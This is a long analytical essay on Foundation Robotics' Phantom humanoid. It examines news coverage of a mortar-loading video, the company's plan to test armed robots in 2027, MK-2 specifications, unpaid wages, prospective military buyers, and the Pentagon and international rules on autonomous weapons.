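Duncan quotes more opponents than Davies or Knight does. In a speech in Geneva, Guterres called the idea of robots taking human lives "morally repugnant", and Pope Leo XIV has also spoken out against autonomous weapons. Gariepy of Clearpath told Duncan that "the technology is not ready yet". All three were talking about autonomous weapons in general, and nobody in the article comments on the video or on how well Phantom loads a mortar.

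Duncan's one word for the robot's pace, "gingerly", was fair to readers, who might otherwise have imagined it working at a soldier's speed. But the video is an odd example of the trend Duncan describes, of machines choosing whom to attack. It does illustrate a willingness to arm robots, since Foundation chose to publicise its robot with a weapon when the best-known robot makers had promised not to arm theirs.

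### Children's blocks in June

A month before Duncan's article, the BBC reporter whose account Hiru News republished visited the company and watched the same model handle coloured blocks. Neither Duncan nor Knight describes making such a visit.

That makes her report the better evidence of what Phantom could do that summer. She could look closely and notice limits, such as the weak hands, that may not show in a short film of a successful load. Duncan's one-sentence description gives little sign of any weakness except slowness.

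Someone who knew only about the mortar would overestimate Phantom, and someone who knew only about the blocks would probably underestimate it. The blocks look childish, but researchers use simple objects because they make it easy to see what went wrong. Foundation controlled what visitors saw on both occasions.

Humanoid Guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*, a summary of the BBC visit, treats Phantom as "less a battlefield robot than an early test case". On this view, the main question is how quickly a company can toughen and power a general-purpose humanoid for outdoor use. This is a sensible view of the MK-1, and it would have applied to the mortar footage as well as it did to the blocks.

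Also in July, the robot failed to load a mortar in front of visitors, but neither Duncan nor Knight mentions it. The visit may have taken place after they finished writing.

### Whether any report joined the video to 2027

Neither Duncan nor Euronews is known to have linked the video to the plan. Népszava covered the interview at length without mentioning the mortar, and Politis also left it out of its account, so the video probably did not come up in the interview.

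No July report is known to have come closer to connecting the video with 2027 than ntv's, published on 25 July. The German broadcaster put a picture of an MK-1 loading a mortar at the top of an article whose headline translates as "Eric Trump's humanoid combat robots are coming closer". Neither the headline nor the summary gives a year. If any July article did connect the video with 2027, it was most likely this one, and the editors would have made the connection themselves.

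The Post's omission of the target year is a little surprising, since Duncan was writing about armed robots four days after Euronews published the company's target year for testing them. He may have interviewed Pathak earlier, or may not have thought a company's target worth reporting.

Loading a mortar is weapons handling, while the tests planned for 2027 are about weaponisation. The robot's ability to load a mortar therefore doesn't show that it will be armed in 2027, though someone who read both articles could easily have drawn that conclusion.

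The line above the headline in ntv's article translates as "Test with Ukrainian military". Because the picture of a robot loading a mortar is right beside those words, many people will also assume that it shows the test, but there is no evidence that Foundation took it in Ukraine.

On 23 July, between the Post's article and ntv's, Jain reported for Reuters that Foundation would use chips from AMD, an American chipmaker, to develop autonomous humanoids for military and industrial use. That may be part of why ntv thought the robots were coming closer. Faster chips can help with vision and planning, but they won't improve the MK-1's wrists.

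Jain also reported that, according to the company, Eric Trump had been an investor since early 2026, a date that had been missing from the argument over his role. IHMC received its large award several months earlier, which makes it harder to argue that he helped obtain that award, but no harder to argue that he might influence later ones. Jain added that Eric Trump and his brother Donald Trump Jr. have also backed the drone maker XTEND and two other companies, Unusual Machines and Powerus, and that the family's stakes in firms competing for defence contracts have drawn scrutiny.

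### What changed in the retelling

Egypt Independent summarised the Post's article a day after it appeared. It described the robot as carrying a shell rather than loading a mortar, and it reversed Duncan's account of Pathak's motives. Duncan wrote that Pathak had wanted an idea that might change the future and had settled on humanlike robots with weapons. Egypt Independent wrote that the project "began with purely commercial motives" and later came to reflect the interest in autonomous weapons. The writer may have misread Duncan's remark that Pathak was looking for his next business.

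Guterres, Gillibrand and Gariepy, the opponents Duncan named, were also replaced by a general list of critics, diplomats and robotics experts. Duncan's statement that the next step "would" follow became a statement that it "will" follow.

These changes don't all favour Foundation. Describing the robot as carrying a shell makes it look less capable, while "will" makes autonomous weapons look more certain. Haste or translation explains this better than a wish to exaggerate. The text may have been translated into Arabic and back into English, since it also spells Pathak's name two ways.

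Népszava changed the date in its 21 July article, which opens by saying that robots "may also use weapons from 2027". Further down, the article correctly reports that Pathak was talking about tests. The opening also treats the robots that Foundation said it had tested in Ukraine as the ones that will carry weapons, but those were MK-1s, and the company's plans for field use depend on the MK-2.

The two papers also differ on what was tested in Ukraine. Politis lists moving supplies and reconnaissance, including mapping the inside of buildings. Népszava also lists clearing buildings, which in military use means searching them for enemies and fighting any who are inside. That is a much bigger claim than mapping them. Either Politis left this out of its summary or Népszava added it. A smaller mistake shows how easily a summary can mix up details. Politis names Stripe and the venture firm Define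 among the investors, but Népszava calls Stripe, a payments company, a venture capital firm.

The website Jewish World Review republished Duncan's article on 21 August and kept his "this month" and "last month". In the reprint, Guterres' July speech therefore appears to have taken place in August, and Trump's June memorandum to date from July.

### Who repeated the Ukraine and contract claims

Nobody is known to have checked the Ukraine claim in July. WIRED and Duncan attributed it to the company. The English headline of the Euronews interview calls Foundation the "firm testing them in Ukraine", which implies the tests are ongoing, while Politis and Népszava report that they have already happened. Egypt Independent mentioned neither the claim nor the contract.

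Attributing a claim to the company is honest, but readers can't tell from "the company says" whether a reporter looked for confirmation and found none, or didn't look. Neither WIRED nor Duncan names a Ukrainian official, a unit or a place. They could have asked Brave1, which later contradicted the company.

The claim also became stronger after WIRED published it. Knight had written that Foundation said it tested the MK-1 with Ukrainian forces. In Gizmodo's *The Killer Robots Have an Eric Trump Problem*, an openly hostile summary of his report, the company had "reportedly deployed" robots in Ukraine "to participate in the conflict". Gizmodo then explained that the company was claiming logistics work, such as picking up supplies, but taking part in a conflict sounds like fighting. Even a writer hostile to Foundation therefore made its robot sound more warlike than the company did.

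Before July, The Next Web had warned that "tested in Ukraine" doesn't mean "deployed in combat" and pointed out that no humanoid had fired a weapon in a conflict. It questioned how much the tests meant but accepted that they had taken place.

WIRED's check of the contracts had little visible effect on later reports. Three days afterwards, Duncan wrote that Foundation "says it holds a $24 million contract with the Pentagon", without mentioning any doubt. He may have finished that part before WIRED published. That cannot explain Tangermann (2026), *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*, which the technology site Futurism published on 15 September. Its summary line describes Foundation as having "recently" signed the $24 million contract, although Time had first reported the figure six months earlier.

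## What arming Phantom in 2027 depends on

Foundation's plan to arm Phantom became more conditional during 2026. In July, Pathak expected to begin testing weapons options in 2027. According to InternetUA, when Foundation presented the MK-2 in November, it described its defence work as mostly logistics and said it might build armed versions if the US military asked for them. The company also said that a person must keep the final decision to use force. This position is closer to what Foundation told Time in March than to the exceptions Pathak described in May and June.

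Foundation could test a robot with a rifle at a shooting range in 2027 without anyone asking it to. Selling an armed robot to an army would be much harder. The MK-2 would have to work outdoors, Foundation would have to stay in business, and a customer would have to want the weapon and have rules that allow it.

### What Foundation has shown of the MK-2

SecurityLab's *Терминаторы выходят из фантастики* (2026), in Russian, gives the fullest account of the new robot, the MK-2. It is slightly bigger than the MK-1, at 183 cm tall and about 88 kg. Pathak says its parts and materials cost half as much. The table compares the MK-2 with the MK-1 and with the plans from earlier in the year, as ThePricer and others reported them.

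| | MK-1 | Plan by summer 2026 | MK-2 in November 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | 20 or 40 kg, depending on the listing | About 79 kg | 90 kg, held close to the body | Company footage on a test rig |
| Weather | No protection | Waterproof and dustproof | Sealed to the IP67 standard | Company footage in water and dust |
| Battery | None, or a small one | Larger | 3 kWh, for four to six hours | Announced only |
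| Getting up after a fall | Not possible | Planned | A design aim | Announced only |
| Learning a task | Cortex, trained on examples | No figure | Cortex II, about 60 demonstrations for some tasks | Announced only |

SecurityLab notes that no independent test has confirmed that the robot can carry its maximum load in bad weather. The company's footage of it lifting 90 kg on a rig does show that its joints are strong enough for at least one lift, but the rig may have kept it from falling over.

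The words "close to the body" matter because a 90 kg load held half a metre in front of the shoulders would put about 220 newton-metres of torque on each one. Foundation's website lists 119 for the MK-1's shoulder. Pathak says the new joint modules perform more than one and a half times as well. If he means torque, that gives around 180, which is still too little. A 14 kg mortar round at the same distance needs only about 34 newton-metres per shoulder, plus the torque needed to hold up the arm itself. The MK-1 was therefore probably already strong enough to load the rounds, and the higher payload helps much more with carrying a crate of them to the mortar.

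IP67 means dust can't get in and the robot survives half an hour under a metre of water. This is a big improvement for a machine that previously had no protection, but it doesn't keep mud off the camera lenses, and Phantom needs its cameras to find the muzzle. Crews can also replace a damaged joint module on the spot, which would be very useful at the front as long as they can keep dirt out during the repair.

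The battery figures imply that Phantom draws 500 to 750 watts on average. Working around the clock, it would need four to six full charges a day, and mortar positions rarely have much electricity. A loader spends most of its time standing still, which may make each charge last longer, but carrying a heavy load drains the battery faster.

Whether the MK-2 can get up after a fall is less clear than the coverage suggests. SecurityLab says the engineers had to pay special attention to this ability. InternetUA lists it among the lessons of the disputed trials in Ukraine and says the new version "partly" fixes the old one's problems. Neither reports that Foundation filmed the robot standing up again. Getting up is one of the easiest features to demonstrate, so the lack of a clear demonstration is a mild reason for doubt.

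For handling a weapon, the hands matter more than anything in the table. Pathak had said that the next hands would have wrists, and ThePricer lists stronger hands among the planned changes. The November accounts describe new arm and leg mechanisms but not new hands. If the MK-2 still has the old hands, it is much better at carrying things but not much better at loading a mortar or changing a magazine.

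Recoil would probably not stop Foundation from testing a light rifle. One shot from a standard infantry rifle gives an impulse of roughly 6 newton-seconds, which would move an 88 kg robot backwards at about seven centimetres per second. A robot that can recover from a shove should be able to handle that. A .50-calibre machine gun, one of the weapons LeBlanc wanted humanoids to use, gives about nine times that impulse with every round, and no standing humanoid of this weight could fire a burst from one without a mount.

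Cortex II might learn to load a mortar from 60 demonstrations, but these may not include rare events. Suppose one round in 100 fails to fire and stays in the tube, where it may still go off. There is a 55 percent chance that 60 ordinary demonstrations would include no such case (0.99^60), and a robot that has never seen one might drop a second round on top of the first. Trainers could solve this for a narrow job like loading by staging misfires. The problem is much harder for a robot that shoots people, because nobody can list all the ways a harmless person may look or move, let alone stage them.

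The schedule has also slipped. In March, Time gave April as the expected date for the MK-2, and in August Pathak still said it would arrive in the coming months. The presentation came in November, seven months after the date Time gave. A weapons test needs only one or two prototypes, so a similar delay in mass production wouldn't necessarily push the test out of 2027.

### Unpaid wages and the hope of $150 million

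Foundation presented the MK-2 while it was failing to pay its employees. By August, the company was short of cash for wages, and employees waited about two days until an existing investor provided a bridge loan, according to Economy Media's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup Foundation Misses Payroll, CNBC Says* (2026). It then missed the 30 October payday altogether. Faisal (2026) reported in *Eric Trump-Backed Humanoid Startup Foundation Loses Staff Health Benefits* that employees were last paid on 15 October and that their health insurance had ended retroactively to that month. Foundation blamed Rippling, the firm that ran its payroll and benefits, but Rippling disputed this.

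In an email to employees on 8 November, Pathak wrote, "This is a timing issue, not an existential one," according to Reuters' *S. Korean firm plans $150 million lifeline for Eric Trump-backed robot maker* (2026). He was counting on Base Group, a South Korean conglomerate, to invest $150 million and set up a joint venture that would supply aluminium for the robots and lithium for their batteries. Base Group confirmed only that it was considering an investment.

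If the money arrives, Pathak will have been right. The money would be about seven times the $21 million Foundation had raised by early 2025, and more than enough to pay the wages and debts. Those debts are around $7 million according to LeBlanc's lawsuit, Focal News reported. One creditor, the South Korean manufacturer Baro Studio, sued in August for $1.25 million. Foundation had ordered $2.2 million of components from it in 2025 as part of a plan to build 100 robots.

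But Base Group is still considering the deal and can walk away, and it had several reasons to hesitate in the last months of 2026. One was that Pathak had borrowed $4.6 million from the company to buy a house. Economy Media's summary dates the loan to 2024, but Pathak's own email and the court documents date it to August 2025. According to the court documents, he was then the only board member and approved the loan himself. He told employees that it "had no relationship to the current cash situation." He may mean that the loan did not cause the shortage, which is possible after 14 months. Repaying it would still help, because if Foundation had 50 employees who each cost $200,000 a year (an invented example), $4.6 million would pay them for five and a half months.

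LeBlanc says Pathak fired him for raising this with the board. According to the complaint, Pathak's stated reason was "embezzlement, misappropriation, or fraud" by LeBlanc. As Faisal points out, no court has decided any of these claims. Either way, Foundation has lost the founder with the military experience, and it had already dismissed its chief robotics engineer in December 2025. An armed version would need both military and robotics knowledge.

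The deal might also take longer than unpaid engineers can wait. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign investments for security risks, may review a large foreign stake in a maker of military robots, and its full process can take three months. Democratic senators were already asking whether a $2 million payment from Base Group to the Trump Organization in 2025 was connected to relief from aluminium tariffs. They could also question an investment in a company that Eric Trump advises.

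Foundation's production targets have shrunk. According to The Next Web, the company originally planned to build 40 robots in 2025, 10,000 in 2026 and 50,000 by the end of 2027. It probably met the first target and has evidently fallen far short of the second. In November, it planned to start production in California in early 2027 with a few hundred MK-2s and to reach several thousand by the end of that year. Focal News gives 5,000 for 2027.

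Even 5,000 is more than 100 times what the company built in 2025. If the parts for one MK-2 cost $30,000, which is a guess, the parts for 5,000 would cost $150 million. That would take all of Base Group's money, leaving none for wages or factory rent. Advance payments from customers could cover some of this. Parts for a few hundred robots would cost closer to $10 million, which Foundation could afford if it were rescued.

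A weapons test would cost very little by comparison, since Foundation already has robots and would need a rifle and a day at a range. But the company needs money to keep enough engineers to make the robot shoot safely. If Foundation fails, another company could buy the design and continue the work, but it might prefer to sell an unarmed robot to factories.

### Who might buy an armed Phantom

In August Pathak said that Foundation was talking to "almost all national security government bodies" and starting to negotiate contracts. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance* (2026), a repost of a Fox News report, includes the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) answer that it had no "non-contractual agreements, pilots, or active prime contracts" with the company. That leaves room for little beyond a subcontract or informal talks. Pathak says he has already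 demonstrated the technology to DHS officials.

Pathak proposed using Phantom for surveillance. It would walk rough ground along the Mexican border, detect people and alert a human officer, who would decide what to do. He thought a pilot could start "tomorrow", although he named weather resistance as one of the current robot's main limits. He would arm the border robots if the government asked, but nothing in the department's answer suggests that it had.

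The Fox report supports only the claim that a company was looking for a customer. Wilkins (2026), in *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border*, reversed this, describing the government as looking for a company to fulfil a contract.

The US Army has shown interest in humanoids more publicly. On 29 September it announced five winners of xTechHumanoid, a competition to assess what commercial humanoids could contribute to future military operations. *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (Terrill, 2026) lists IHMC Robotics among the winners, with a robot called Alex. It is not clear whether Foundation entered, but it is connected to IHMC through its subsidiary Boardwalk, which had been selling a humanoid upper body also called Alex. The Army may therefore have rewarded a robot related to Phantom, but IHMC's prize doesn't make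 the Army a customer of Foundation.

The competition is also weak evidence of demand for armed robots. An army that runs a contest to find out what humanoids might be good for has not yet decided that it wants them, let alone that they should carry guns.

Fedorov in Ukraine is the buyer in the greatest hurry. He launched his Army of Robots on 26 September and wants a first battlefield result from a "humanoid-like" robot within six months, by late March 2027, around the time Foundation hopes to be producing the MK-2. He told Livingstone there was no time for research, so he would first invest in companies whose weapons had already been tested and shown some promise in the market. His team would then try each product with troops and expand whatever worked.

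Foundation has no known role in the programme, although it looks like an obvious candidate because few other companies want to send a humanoid to war. Its weapons are untested, and Brave1 has said that the company's demonstration in Ukraine never took place. Fedorov is a former minister and can't place orders for the army himself. He can offer money and introductions, which Foundation badly needs, but the company couldn't pay its staff in November, which makes it a risky choice for a programme with a six-month deadline.

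The term "humanoid-like" is loose enough that Fedorov could succeed without a humanoid. A vehicle with a weapon and two mechanical arms might count as his first result. The film he showed at the launch included crab-like machines. Nearly all the ground robots Ukraine uses today have a human operator, usually connected through Starlink.

The US military is still the most important customer, since Foundation says it would arm Phantom if the military asked. A request could come quickly if an official or commander wanted to try the idea, and it would not have to be public. Without a request, Foundation could still run a test in 2027 mainly to attract buyers, much as it used the mortar video.

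### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated by the Biden administration in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a human in the loop, because a commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on.

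The directive would barely affect a Phantom that loads a mortar, because people would still decide when to fire and the policy exempts ordinary unguided rounds. The Army would still have to show that the robot was safe around explosives, under the same sort of testing it requires of any equipment that handles ammunition. That testing would be demanding for a robot whose success rate is unknown.

A Phantom that fired a rifle under remote control would need more testing, but it would not count as autonomous because an operator would still choose each target. A Phantom that picked its own targets would need approval from senior Pentagon officials twice, before formal development and again before the military could field it. The officials would have to be satisfied that it works as intended in realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to fool it, and that it stops when it should. The deputy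 secretary of defence can waive the review in an urgent case.

Some defensive weapons are exempt from the review, including supervised systems that protect bases and vehicles from attacks too fast for people to handle. Pathak gives a similar-sounding reason for letting a robot decide alone in time-critical situations. The exemption for these systems covers targets such as missiles and drones, so it wouldn't apply to a humanoid that shoots a person in a stairwell.

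The Pentagon is rewriting the directive, as Duncan reported in July. A revision could remove one of the two reviews or widen the exemptions, and it wouldn't need a vote in Congress because the directive is policy, not law. This could save months for an autonomous Phantom but would make little difference to a loading robot or a remotely controlled one, since neither needs the senior review now. Even for an autonomous Phantom, I'd be surprised if the reviews were the main obstacle, because the robot may not have proper wrists.

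The Senate defence bill that Duncan described would also give officials a reason to pay for experiments, if Congress passes its instruction to "maximize" the use of AI and autonomous systems. An experiment with a robot that loads weapons is easy to approve. But the bill would keep human commanders responsible for the use of force, and a commander who has to answer for the mistakes of a robot that fires weapons may reasonably ask for better evidence than a company video.

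The directive binds the Pentagon, not Foundation, so a private test at a range would fall under firearms law. Federal law treats a mortar and its explosive rounds as "destructive devices", which their owners have to register. A semi-automatic rifle is much easier to obtain, so it might be simpler for Foundation to have Phantom fire a rifle than load a live mortar. The directive wouldn't bind DHS either, so an armed robot at the border would have to satisfy that department's own rules on deadly force. Sending an armed Phantom to Ukraine would require an export licence.

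### The laws of war and the UN talks

International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions, and avoid attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians. Attackers must call off an attack if they learn that the target is civilian.

With a robot loader, nearly all of these duties stay with the observer, the leader and the gunner, but the last one involves the robot. If the leader shouts "stop" while a human loader is holding a round over the muzzle, the loader doesn't let go. Phantom would need a stop command that works until it releases the round, even if the radio is jammed or the software is halfway through a learned movement. Foundation could build and test this fairly easily, and any sensible mortar crew would insist on it.

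A robot that fires at people has to meet much harder demands. If an operator controls it, they have to see well enough through the cameras to tell a fighter from a resident and to notice when someone is wounded or surrendering. If the robot decides alone, its software has to make those judgments. A robot that recognises rifles very well could still shoot someone who is holding one out to give it up. This is a practical problem, because soldiers have already surrendered to a ground robot in Ukraine.

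Countries that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, including Ukraine, must review whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it. The United States hasn't joined, but the Pentagon conducts its own legal reviews. An armed Phantom would clearly need a review. Lawyers could disagree about whether a Phantom that only loads a mortar needs one, since the mortar is an old weapon and the robot merely replaces a member of its crew.

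The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons have taken place in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement and is due to report to a review conference in November 2026. In broad terms, the drafts would ban weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and restrict the rest, for example by limiting where, for how long and against what they may operate.

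The group works by consensus, so any government can block a result, and American officials have resisted new standards. Even if the members agreed to negotiate a treaty, writing, signing and ratifying it would take years, and it would bind only the countries that joined. A treaty is therefore very unlikely to stop a test in 2027.

The drafts would not cover a Phantom that loads a mortar on command or one that shoots under an operator's control. They could eventually affect a Phantom that shoots without an operator's control. If Ukraine joined a treaty and the United States did not, Foundation might have to sell the same robot with different software in each country.
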